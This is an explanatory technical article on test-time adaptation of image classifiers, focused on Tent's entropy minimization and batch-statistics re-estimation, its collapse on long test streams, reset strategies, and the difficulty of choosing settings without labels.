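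Grandvalet and Bengio also tried data that broke their assumption. The examples formed two clusters, but the true class boundary ran through the middle of each cluster instead of between them. The entropy term did no harm because they used held-out labelled examples to choose λ, and the chosen value was close to zero. A model in use has no labelled examples for choosing λ this way.

Entropy minimization is still useful in training. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that plain entropy minimization averaged 96.4% accuracy in semi-supervised training on CIFAR-10.

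### Recomputing the batch statistics

Tent also relies on re-estimating batch statistics, which requires no loss or gradient steps. Two other papers tested re-estimation alone in June 2020, the month Tent appeared.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues re-estimated each feature's mean and variance on all 50,000 images with one corruption at one severity. ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. With only eight images at a time it still reached 48.6%, because they blended in the training statistics:

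mean used = N / (N + n) × training mean + n / (N + n) × batch mean

Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N is the number of images that the training statistics count for. With n = 8 and N = 16, for example, the training mean has a weight of two thirds. At N = 16, adapting to even a single image improved on the frozen network, whereas at N = 0 about eight images were needed to match the frozen network. Schneider and colleagues take the overall gain as a sign that the features the network relies on are still present in corrupted images, but with the wrong mean and scale.

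In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recomputed the normalization statistics for every test batch and found that about 100 images per batch were enough. They could also store the statistics of the first batch with a given corruption and reuse them for all later batches with that corruption. This removed most of a prediction's dependence on the other images in its batch and reduced performance only slightly.

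Re-estimation corrects only a shift that many images share. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, it reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The training statistics still fitted these photographs, so an estimate from one batch could only be less accurate.

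Very large training sets also removed the benefit. Schneider and colleagues found that adaptation did not help networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. For a network trained on 300 million additional images, Nado and colleagues got worse results with adaptation than with the training statistics. They suspect that such a large collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones.

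### How Tent works

Wang and colleagues added entropy minimization to this procedure. Their method, Tent (short for "test entropy"), changes only the learned scale γ and shift β that batch normalization applies to each feature. These make up less than 1% of the network's weights. The other weights are the model's only remaining record of the training data, and Wang and colleagues worried that changing them could take the model too far from its training.

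1. Discard the training statistics, and freeze all the weights except the scales and shifts.
2. Run a batch of test images through the network, computing each feature's mean and variance on that batch, layer by layer.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average over the batch.
5. Take a gradient step on that average, which changes every γ and β slightly.
6. Use the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

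As in dynamic evaluation, the model predicts on each batch before updating, so a batch benefits only from the updates made on earlier batches. Tent adds one gradient computation per image. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025. They also ran an offline version, which updates on the whole test set before classifying all of it.

### The entropy gradient for two classes

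The effect of step 5 is easiest to see with the street camera's two classes. Let z be the score for "pedestrian", so that a positive score means pedestrian and a negative one means cyclist. The probability of a pedestrian is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

When p rises slightly, H changes at the rate ln((1 − p) / p), which equals −z. When z rises slightly, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates gives

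change in H per unit of z = −z × p × (1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the gradient has the opposite sign to the score. A step against the gradient therefore pushes every nonzero score further from zero. The formula does not include the correct label.

The table compares this with the cross-entropy gradient, which needs the label:

| Probability of pedestrian | Score z | Entropy gradient | Cross-entropy gradient if it is a pedestrian | Cross-entropy gradient if it is a cyclist |
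|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.097 | −0.400 | +0.600 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | −0.222 | −0.200 | +0.800 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.007 | −0.001 | +0.999 |

If the model is 99.9% sure that a cyclist is a pedestrian, training with labels would correct the score with almost the largest possible gradient. Entropy minimization pushes the score very slightly further in the wrong direction. Entropy minimization has the most influence on moderately confident predictions. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, put the peak influence at a probability of about 0.82.

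Training on a pseudo-label treats the figure as a pedestrian whether or not it is one, which gives the gradient in the fourth column. At a probability of 0.6, this gradient is four times as large as the entropy gradient. Mummadi and colleagues consider that a drawback because the model learns most from its least reliable predictions. They think entropy minimization has a milder form of the same problem. Once most predictions are above 0.82, the less confident ones dominate the updates, and the most reliable ones contribute almost nothing. Their alternative loss has a gradient of the same size at every level of confidence.

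Higher confidence does not by itself make a classifier better. Suppose the camera's 60% predictions are right 60% of the time. The average cross-entropy gradient is then zero, as it was for a language model training on its own text. So 60% is already the best probability to give, and raising it increases the expected loss. Entropy minimization can make such a classifier more accurate only through the weights that the images share.

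### Light fog and heavy fog

Suppose the camera's classifier has a single adjustable weight, a shift it adds to every score. In clear weather, pedestrians score 3 and cyclists −3, and the two are equally common. Light fog lowers every score by 2. Heavy fog also makes the two classes look more alike, so pedestrians score 0.5 and cyclists −1.5.

| | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (pedestrian / cyclist) | 1 / −5 | 0.5 / −1.5 |
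| Entropy gradient from a pedestrian | −0.197 | −0.118 |
| Entropy gradient from a cyclist | +0.033 | +0.224 |
| Sum | −0.163 | +0.106 |
| Effect of a step on the shift | rises | falls |
| Scores after many steps | 3 / −3 | both far below zero |

In both cases, the classifier labels every figure correctly at first. In light fog, its predictions for cyclists are confident and contribute little to the gradient, so the pedestrians move the shift upward until the two groups' gradients balance, which happens at the clear-weather scores. In heavy fog, the cyclists' scores are near the point where the gradient is largest, while the pedestrians' scores are too close to zero to produce an equally large gradient in the opposite direction, so the shift falls. By the time it reaches −3, the average entropy has dropped from 0.82 bits to 0.24 bits, and the classifier labels every pedestrian as a cyclist.

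The two cases differ in whether Grandvalet and Bengio's assumption holds, since the classes are far apart in light fog and close together in heavy fog. The example is much simpler than Tent, which adjusts thousands of scales and shifts. Tent also re-estimates the normalization statistics, which would remove some uniform offsets before any gradient step.

If the shift keeps falling, the entropy approaches zero. A model that gives the same class a probability of 1 for every image has an entropy of −1 × log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. A model that is certain and always right has the same entropy, and therefore the same loss. Wang and colleagues optimize over whole batches, but this does not rule out the constant answer, because one change to a shared shift can move a whole batch toward the same class. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes the constant answer as an easy shortcut for the model, and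 according to *TIPI* (2023), Tent often ends up giving it when batches are small.

One remedy is to look at the average prediction as well. In a batch that is half pedestrians and half cyclists, the predictions of a confident and correct model average 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while those of a model that always answers "cyclist" average 0/100, which has an entropy of zero. Mummadi and colleagues therefore add a term that penalizes the model when its average prediction over recent batches departs from the expected mix of classes. Someone has to supply that mix, and if it is outdated after a label shift, the term would penalize correct predictions.

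### How much of the gain came from normalization

Wang and colleagues compared Tent with re-estimated statistics alone, so the effects of the method's two parts can be separated. The figures are error rates in percent. The CIFAR results are for severity 5 with offline adaptation, and the ImageNet-C results are averages over all severities with online adaptation.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
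|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 40.8 | 67.2 | 59.5 |
| Test-time training with rotation | 17.5 | 45.0 | not reported |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 17.3 | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7 | 41.2 | not reported |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 | 44.0 |
| Share of Tent's gain from the statistics alone | 89% | 82% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent reduced error by 26.5 percentage points, 23.5 from replacing the batch statistics and 3 from the entropy steps. The entropy steps mattered more on ImageNet-C, where they contributed 5.9 of the 15.5 points. Tent's 44.0% error rate on ImageNet-C was a record at the time. The previous record, 50.2%, had required special training on adversarial noise.

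Re-estimation reduced error on CIFAR-10-C partly by repairing a weakness in batch normalization itself, since Sun and colleagues' frozen network, which used group normalization, had an error about 6 points lower than the frozen network here.

The entropy steps changed the network's features differently from normalization. When Wang and colleagues plotted the features on noisy images, re-estimating the normalization statistics moved them back toward the features of clean images. Tent moved them away from the clean-image features and closer to those of a network adapted with the correct labels. The learned scales and shifts also worked on new images. Adapting on a separate, larger set of corrupted images and then testing on the usual ones lowered the CIFAR-100-C error further, from 37.3% to 34.2%.

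Tent also reduced error on some shifts other than corruptions. A network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, misclassified 18.2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Re-estimating the normalization statistics reduced the error to 15.7%, and Tent reduced it to 10.0% after one pass through the test set. On VisDA-C, Tent reduced the error from 56.1% to 45.6%.

### Failures in the original paper

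In the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN, Tent made the network worse. Adaptation raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%, not far from the 90% expected from random guessing among ten digits. A domain adaptation method that could also use the labelled training images reached an error of 38.7%.

Tent may have done harm on the way from MNIST to SVHN because the network's leading class was wrong for seven digits out of ten, so most entropy steps reinforced a mistake. But Tent can still help when the initial error is high. The frozen network's error on CIFAR-100-C was almost as high, at 67.2%, and Tent nearly halved it. Re-estimating the statistics alone brought that error down to 42.6%, so the leading class was usually right by the time the entropy steps could act on it. Wang and colleagues do not report what re-estimation alone did on SVHN, so either part of the method could have caused the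 harm.

Tent brought no improvement on the natural photographs of CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2. Most of its gains elsewhere come from re-estimating normalization statistics. The results of Schneider and colleagues and of Nado and colleagues suggest that this step has nothing to correct on ImageNetV2, which would partly explain the lack of improvement.

The results depended on which weights were updated. Updating all the weights never improved on the frozen network. Updating only the last layer could help at first, but further steps reduced accuracy. On VisDA-C, however, updating every layer except the final classifier lowered the error to 39.6%, from 45.6% with Tent's usual updates. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger shift in that benchmark.

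Tent also needs a batch, so it cannot adapt to one photograph, classify it and reset before the next. Segmentation is an exception, because the network makes a prediction for each of the many pixels in an image. Wang and colleagues took a network trained on video game scenes and adapted it to one real street image at a time, taking ten steps on each. The adapted network scored 36.4 on a measure of overlap with the correct segmentation, compared with 28.8 for the frozen network.

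Even where Tent lowered the average error, lower entropy was a weak sign of a better prediction. On CIFAR-100-C, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in cross-entropy loss was only 0.22. Wang and colleagues note in their conference slides that Tent mostly reduces both entropy and loss, but that the loss sometimes rises while the entropy falls.

Each of these tests covered a single kind of shift. On longer and more varied streams, Tent's accuracy can rise at first and later fall below that of the frozen network.

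### Was entropy a better choice than an auxiliary task?

Wang and colleagues preferred entropy because it is computed from the predictions the user cares about, and because it requires no auxiliary task, no branch for such a task and no retraining. Besides the link between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images, they found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the frozen network's entropy and its loss across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-100.

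Tent has the practical advantage of running on an ordinary trained network with batch normalization, but its accuracy advantage is less convincing. Tent beat rotation by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, but re-estimating the normalization statistics without any loss also beat rotation, by 0.2 points. Most of Tent's improvement over the frozen network comes from this re-estimation, so it is fairer to compare how much each loss adds to it. In Liu and colleagues' later experiments on CIFAR-10-C, rotation had an error 1.4 points below that of re-estimation, and their contrastive task with feature matching was 5.9 points below. Tent's margin over re-estimation in the earlier comparison was 3 points. The networks and training differed, so the margins are only roughly comparable, but they do not suggest that entropy is better than a well-chosen auxiliary task.

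On the natural photographs of CIFAR-10.1, even rotation lowered the error slightly, while Tent did not. Rotation and reconstruction can also adapt a classifier to a single image, which Tent cannot do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but add that adapting to a single image requires the right auxiliary task.

Entropy minimization reinforces the model's current predictions, so it is least reliable when those predictions are poor and adaptation is most needed, as when adapting a model from MNIST to SVHN. Entropy's close connection to the main task does not prevent this failure.

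Wang and colleagues also wrote that using entropy does not require the care that goes into choosing an auxiliary task. Their own experiments show that it still takes some care to choose which weights to update, because the best choice for VisDA-C was different from the best choice for corrupted photographs. As with the difficulty of a reconstruction task, the researchers could compare the options only because they had labels for the test images.

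Entropy minimization has remained popular despite these reservations, apparently because it is convenient. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) calls it the dominant choice for a wide range of test-time adaptation methods, and the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) finds that most continual adaptation methods build on it, usually with other losses. Some recent work does separate Tent's two parts, entropy minimization and the re-estimation of normalization statistics. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares both Tent and a later method that updates only on selected images with re-estimated statistics alone. The comparison is meant to show whether the selective method behaves like entropy minimization or has in effect reverted to normalization.

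## Long test streams and the collapse they revealed

In the ImageNet-C tests of Tent, the model returned to its source weights after each corruption, or every 50,000 images (about 780 batches). A street camera that takes one picture a second would reach that point after 14 hours. The resets in effect came before damage could build up, although they were part of the test and not of the method.

Later researchers joined the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one stream of 750,000 images and ran it without restarting the model between corruptions. Tent's accuracy fell as the stream went on and averaged 15.6%, below the frozen ResNet-50's 18.0%. Two newer methods, CoTTA and ETA, averaged 34.0% and 43.8%. CoTTA trains a model to match a slowly changing average of its own past weights, and ETA minimizes entropy only on images selected as reliable and not redundant.

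Press and colleagues thought this stream was still too short and uneven to trust. CoTTA was still losing accuracy when the images ran out, so nobody could tell whether it would level off or collapse. Some corruptions are also far harder than others, so a drop halfway through the stream might mean either that the model is failing or that the images have become harder. The corruptions also switch abruptly, whereas real changes, such as dust gathering on a lens, can be gradual. Collapse was even harder to detect with small images. Tent never collapsed when Press and colleagues ran it on 100 million images made from CIFAR-10-C.

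### Streams of constant difficulty

Press and colleagues' replacement, Continuously Changing Corruptions, applies two corruptions to every image and raises the severity of one as it lowers the other. They first divided the severity scale into 21 levels, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. With 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 21 levels for each corruption in a pair, there are 92,610 combinations. They measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for each combination, or about 463 million images in total.

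The program uses these measurements to plan a route from one corruption to the next. To move from motion blur to Gaussian noise, for example, it either lowers the blur by 0.25 or raises the noise by 0.25 at each step, following the route that keeps the frozen model's average accuracy closest to a target. At medium difficulty, this transition takes about 34 steps. When the blur reaches zero, the program picks a third corruption and starts moving toward it.

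The targets are 34% for the easy streams, 17% for the medium ones and 2% for the hard ones. At each step along the route, the program draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, depending on how fast the conditions should change, and crops and flips them at random. Three difficulties, three speeds and three orders of corruptions make 27 streams. Each has 7.5 million images, equivalent to 87 days of images from the street camera.

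The streams are still artificial. Each of the 50,000 validation photographs appears about 150 times per stream, in different crops and under different corruptions, and the classes are always well mixed. But a fall in accuracy now reflects a change in the model, because the images are about equally hard throughout.

### What happened to each method

The table gives average accuracy in percent for ResNet-50. EATA is ETA with a weight penalty, and the last row is ETA with periodic resets.

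| Method | 750,000-image stream | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mummadi and colleagues' loss | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
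| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA had the best score of any published method on the shorter stream but one of the worst on the medium ones. Its 1.1% there is an average over whole streams, so it must have failed early. If ETA classified 30% of images correctly before its collapse, it could have kept that up for less than 4% of the stream, or under 300,000 images. On the easy streams it stayed above the frozen model, but re-estimating the statistics without any gradient steps did slightly better, at 42.6%.

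Re-estimating the statistics never caused a collapse in these tests. A model that recomputes them for each batch keeps nothing from earlier batches, so the length of the stream cannot reduce its accuracy. Re-estimation also accounts for about half of the best method's gain over the frozen model: 8.5 of 15.2 points on the easy streams and 10.6 of 21.6 on the medium ones.

EATA was the only published method that stayed above the frozen ResNet-50 at all three levels. With a vision transformer, however, it averaged 38.5% on the medium streams, below the frozen transformer's 42.0%. This shortfall had not appeared on the 750,000-image stream, where EATA scored 44.4% and the frozen transformer 40.1%.

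Some of these numbers changed substantially when Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran several methods on the same benchmark in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. They got 19.0% instead of 1.1% for ETA on the medium streams, and 0.8% instead of 8.7% for EATA on the hard ones, which put EATA below the frozen ResNet-50 there. Differences in code may be partly responsible. EATA's official code computes its penalty from clean ImageNet images, but Press and colleagues used images from the stream because the method is not supposed to have access to training conditions. Considering both sets of results, none of the seven published methods in the table beats the frozen network at every level.

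### Resetting every 1,000 steps

The method in the last row, which Press and colleagues named RDumb, restores the source weights after every 1,000 steps of 64 images and starts adapting again. For the street camera, this reset would happen about every 18 hours. With ResNet-50, this simple rule had the highest average in every column, though its lead over EATA on the hard streams was smaller than the variation between runs.

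Resetting works because adaptation is fast and the decline afterwards is slower. On four extra ImageNet-C corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps. A reset therefore causes a short stretch of poor predictions but removes the errors that have built up since the last one.

A made-up example shows the tradeoff in choosing how often to reset. Suppose accuracy is 30% just after a reset, rises steadily to 50% over 200 steps, and then falls by one percentage point every 400 steps. The middle column gives the resulting average accuracy for different reset intervals, and the right-hand column gives what Press and colleagues measured on the spare corruptions.

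| Steps between resets | Average in the example (%) | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 36.3 | 42.1 |
| 250 | 42.0 | 44.4 |
| 500 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| 1,000 | 47.2 | 46.7 |
| 1,500 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| 2,000 | 47.0 | 46.4 |

Accuracy is still rising for most of a very short interval, but over a long one the decline adds up. At 10,000 steps, average accuracy in the example would fall to 37.8%. The exact choice hardly matters between 500 and 2,000 steps, where measured accuracies differ by only 0.7 points.

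Resets also make the length of the stream irrelevant, because no adaptation carries over from one interval to the next. But the model can still do worse than the frozen one, since adaptation can do harm within a single interval. Press and colleagues tried nine network designs. With one of them, a Swin Transformer, the reset method averaged 8.0% on the hard streams, while the frozen network scored 9.3%.

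### When to reset

Resets on a fixed schedule happen regardless of how well the model is doing. Lim and colleagues ran ETA on the hard streams and compared accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with accuracy in the ten after it. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the others raised it by 4.3 points. That averages to an immediate loss of about 2 points per reset, which later gains have to offset. After a harmful reset, the model needed an average of 214 batches to recover its earlier accuracy, a fifth of the interval between resets.

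Their method therefore uses the model's predictions to decide when to reset. It averages the class scores over each batch, turns the averages into probabilities, and measures how concentrated these are. If the batch contains many classes, a working model spreads the probability widely, but a model that is starting to collapse puts most of it on a few. The method resets when the concentration rises above its running average. It restores only the layers nearest the output, and it restores more of them when the rise is sharper. A further term pulls important weights back toward the values they had earlier in the stream.

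The next table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50. ROID is a method that already mixes the source weights back into the model as it adapts.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, adaptive reset | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
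| ROID, adaptive reset | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The adaptive version is well ahead on the hard streams but only 2 or 3 points ahead elsewhere. Both the timing and the partial reset seem to matter. In a smaller test on hard streams with ROID, restoring all the layers lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 16.0%, and replacing the adaptive timing with a fixed interval lowered it to 17.2%. That interval was 20,000 steps, so the test does not show how much adaptive timing improves on resetting every 1,000 steps.

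The original streams may also make a fixed reset schedule look better than it is, because conditions within each stream change at a fixed pace. When Lim and colleagues randomized the duration of each corruption, ROID scored 16.0% on hard streams with periodic resets and 16.5% without them. ETA still gained about 10 points from the same schedule. Regular resets evidently help most when a method has no other protection against collapse.

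Full resets also discard knowledge that could be useful again. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four difficult corruptions 20 times. ROID's accuracy rose from 35.7% in the first round to 43.0% in the last with adaptive resets, but barely changed with periodic resets, from 35.6% to 35.8%.

Predictions can suddenly become concentrated for harmless reasons, such as a convoy of lorries passing the camera, and without labels the method cannot distinguish this from collapse. Lim and colleagues accept the false alarms. In one of their tests, a lower threshold caused more unnecessary resets, but accuracy still rose, which they attribute to the resets interrupting updates from lopsided batches.

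Tuning is the bigger concern. The fixed schedule has one number to choose, while the adaptive method has at least five, including the speed of the running average and the smallest share of layers to restore. Lim and colleagues chose these values on 5% of a single hard stream and used them for all their benchmarks. The values carried over well, but a user whose conditions resemble none of these benchmarks would have no way to check them.

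### Choosing settings without labels

Press and colleagues chose their interval on spare corruptions for which they had labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) had proposed this as general practice, with the settings chosen on those corruptions and then kept for all other datasets. The rule is reasonable, but it can fail even when both benchmarks apply artificial corruptions to the same collection of photographs. On the spare corruptions, EATA did best with a penalty strength of 100, scoring 47.1% against 44.0% for the default of 2,000. On the long streams the default did better, scoring 8.7% on the hard ones against 3.8% for a strength of 100. Press and colleagues went back to the default because of its results on the long streams, a choice that required test labels.

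Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, varied Tent's learning rate and number of steps and found that bad choices could lower accuracy by up to 59.2 points. They also tried picking the best version of the model for each batch using the true labels, which users don't have. This still performed poorly later in the stream, because the weights that score highest on the current batch are not necessarily a good starting point for later batches. Even with settings tuned on labels, no method handled every kind of distribution shift they tested.

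Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much of the reported improvement remains when settings are chosen without test labels. They ran Tent with eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, and EATA with eight more that also varied its own settings, on five datasets in batches of ten images. They then used several rules to choose a combination. Some rules need no labels, such as choosing the run with the lowest entropy or the run whose predictions change least when the images are slightly altered. Another measures how tightly the features of similar images cluster. Two more need labels, but not for the test images. One uses accuracy on the original kind of data after adaptation, and the other uses the best settings from another benchmark.

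The frozen networks averaged 44.2% over the five datasets. The table gives each method's average gain over that figure, in percentage points. AdaContrast uses a contrastive task like Liu and colleagues', and MEMO adapts to altered copies of each image and resets before the next image.

| Rule for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | +4.1 | +6.7 | +7.0 | +4.6 |
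| Labels for 100 test images | +3.3 | +5.2 | +6.8 | +4.0 |
| Accuracy on source data | +2.4 | +3.1 | +6.9 | +4.2 |
| Best settings on another benchmark | +3.8 | +2.0 | +6.3 | +4.3 |
| Consistent predictions | +2.9 | +2.5 | −23.5 | +3.5 |
| Tight clusters | −1.4 | −3.3 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| Lowest entropy | −27.9 | −30.8 | +4.6 | +3.1 |

EATA beats Tent by 2.6 points when all the test labels are used to choose settings. It does worse than Tent under four of the five rules that choose settings without test labels, and it loses more than half of its lead under the fifth. Part of its apparent advantage came from having more settings to tune.

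Entropy is the worst criterion for choosing among runs of the two methods that minimize it. A model that gives every image the same class has almost no entropy, so choosing the run with the lowest entropy tends to select the one that has collapsed most completely. The consistency rule fails similarly for AdaContrast. The rules that work measure something the method is not already optimizing, but this is easier to see with the test labels.

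The rule has little effect on MEMO's results. Cygert and colleagues credit this to MEMO's reset after every image, which keeps bad settings from doing lasting damage. However, it took about 38 times as long as Tent on ImageNet-C.

On DomainNet, both entropy methods did worse than no adaptation, although the averages don't show it. A network trained on photographs has to recognize clip art, sketches and paintings. The frozen network scored 54.7%, while Tent reached 52.2% and EATA 54.4%, even with the best settings selected using the test labels.

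Longer streams make it even harder to choose settings. With settings taken from ImageNet-C, Tent scored 59.6% on one pass through CIFAR-100-C. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the images ten times, the same rule for choosing settings gave 28.7%, far below the frozen network's 53.6%. Tent's best run on the longer stream still reached 60.4%, and choosing settings by accuracy on source data led to that run. AdaContrast's best run on the longer stream scored 49.5%, below the frozen network.

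Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that CoTTA's performance also depends on the length of the test stream. Updating its averaged weights very slowly worked better than keeping them fixed over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, but much worse after 100. Someone choosing the update rate would have to know in advance how long the model will run.

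### When the images cannot settle the choice

Better rules might close some of this gap, but not all of it. Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that if two equally likely situations look the same to the user but call for different actions, any rule will be wrong at least half the time.

Suppose the street camera's classifier scores pedestrians around 3 and cyclists around −3, with the boundary at zero, and the average score drifts from 0 to −1. If fog has lowered every score by 1, the boundary should move down to −1, halfway between the new averages of 2 and −4. But the average would also be −1 if both groups scored as before and two thirds of the people were now cyclists. In that case the boundary should move slightly up, because an ambiguous figure is now more likely to be a cyclist, and moving it down would make the classifier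 worse. The average score alone cannot distinguish the two cases, although the full distribution of scores might.

Even when fog is the only possible cause, a correction pays only if the drift is large compared with the noise in the estimate. For classes centred at μ and −μ with a spread of σ, Jhawar and Wang show that the break-even drift for a batch of n images is approximately

√(μ² + σ²) / √n

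With μ = 3 and σ = 1, this is about 0.32 for 100 images and 0.16 for 400. For smaller drifts, the unadapted model makes fewer errors.

They then tested the choice on real networks with five options: the frozen model, re-estimated statistics, Tent, ROID and one other entropy-based method. From CIFAR-100-C they built 270 pairs of streams, each pair containing the same images in a different order. The best option changed with the order in 157 pairs. A rule that uses only overall statistics, such as average confidence, picks the same option for both orders, so it has to be wrong for at least one order in each of those pairs. The frozen model was the best option for about half of all the CIFAR-100-C streams in this experiment.

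A selector that also tracked how the frozen model's predictions changed along the stream came within 0.3 points of the best option on average, compared with 1.2 for the best existing selector and 5.0 for never adapting. On streams with a randomized structure, however, the existing selector was slightly better. Jhawar and Wang trained these selectors on other streams with known labels, so a user would need labelled examples from conditions roughly like those the model will face.

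## Why entropy minimization helps at first and then fails

Tent uses the same loss and update rule throughout, yet its accuracy on a long stream can rise and then fall. Wang and colleagues expected accuracy to rise because confident predictions are more often correct, so training on them should mostly reinforce right answers. That reasoning does not predict a fall, and later work suggests it does not explain most of the rise either.

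### Gains from images the model got wrong

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning in *The Entropy Enigma*, using ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They set some images aside for testing and, from the rest, removed the 45% that the model classified correctly before adaptation. They then ran Tent on the remaining images for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the test images.

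When Press and colleagues removed every image the model initially classified correctly, Tent still raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when it used all the images. Accuracy should have dropped if the model were learning from its confident correct predictions, because it started with a wrong answer for every remaining image. The model was also more confident, on average, about the removed images, which had a mean entropy of 1.85 against 2.84 for the full set. Even removing every image whose correct class was among the model's top ten guesses left a gain of 7.9 points. Removing the images with the lowest entropy, whether or not the model had classified them correctly, also made little difference.

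An entropy minimization step only makes the model more confident in the class it already ranks highest for an image, so the gain in accuracy has to come from changes to the scales and shifts that all the images share. These changes can undo some of the distortion that the noise causes, even if every prediction used to compute them is wrong.

### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Press and colleagues looked for the source of the gain in the network's features, the numbers it computes for each image just before classifying it. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on each of many corrupted versions of ImageNet. They split each run at its point of highest accuracy and measured two things on images from 16 easily distinguished classes.

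The silhouette score compares an image's distance to the other images in its cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so it is high when clusters are compact and well separated. The shift distance is the average distance from each cluster's centre to the centre of the matching class on clean photographs.

The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, before and after the peak in accuracy. Before the peak, the clusters stayed close to the clean class centres, and the datasets whose clusters tightened most tended to gain the most accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). After the peak, the clusters kept tightening but moved away from the clean centres, and the further they moved, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79). Tent does not change the classifier's final layer, which still divides the features according to where the training images were, so even a tight cluster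 gets the wrong label as a whole if it is in the wrong place.

Press and colleagues compare entropy minimization to expectation-maximization, a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and re-estimating the clusters from those points. The points ordinarily stay fixed, but each update in entropy minimization also moves them because it changes the network that computes them. In a small simulation with movable points, they gathered into the right clusters if the cluster centres started in the right places. If the centres started slightly off, the clustering looked good at first and then mixed the classes.

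The account fits a wide range of corruptions, but the evidence that drift causes the fall in accuracy is only a correlation. All the runs had the same length, so when accuracy peaked early on a dataset, more time remained for both drift and accuracy loss. Drift might therefore not explain the whole fall.

### A skew that exists before adaptation

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* traces the failure to the distribution shift, which can push the clusters of different classes together before the first update, so that the model already predicts one class far too often. Entropy minimization then tightens the merged cluster.

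The paper compares the percentage of images that a model assigns to one class before and after adaptation. In two of the tests, a network trained on tissue samples from one hospital has to classify samples from another as normal tissue or tumour.

| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
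| ImageNet, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Entropy minimization corrected most of a mild skew at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 it worsened a strong skew until the model produced the same output for every input. Before any adaptation, the network classified a quarter of the photographs with heavy fog as geysers, perhaps because a geyser looks like a cloud of steam.

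In the third row, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. This row uses the same corruption and severity as the experiment that removed correctly classified images, but its network used a different kind of normalization. Wrong predictions may be harmless, or even useful, when they are spread over many classes, and harmful when most of them are for the same class.

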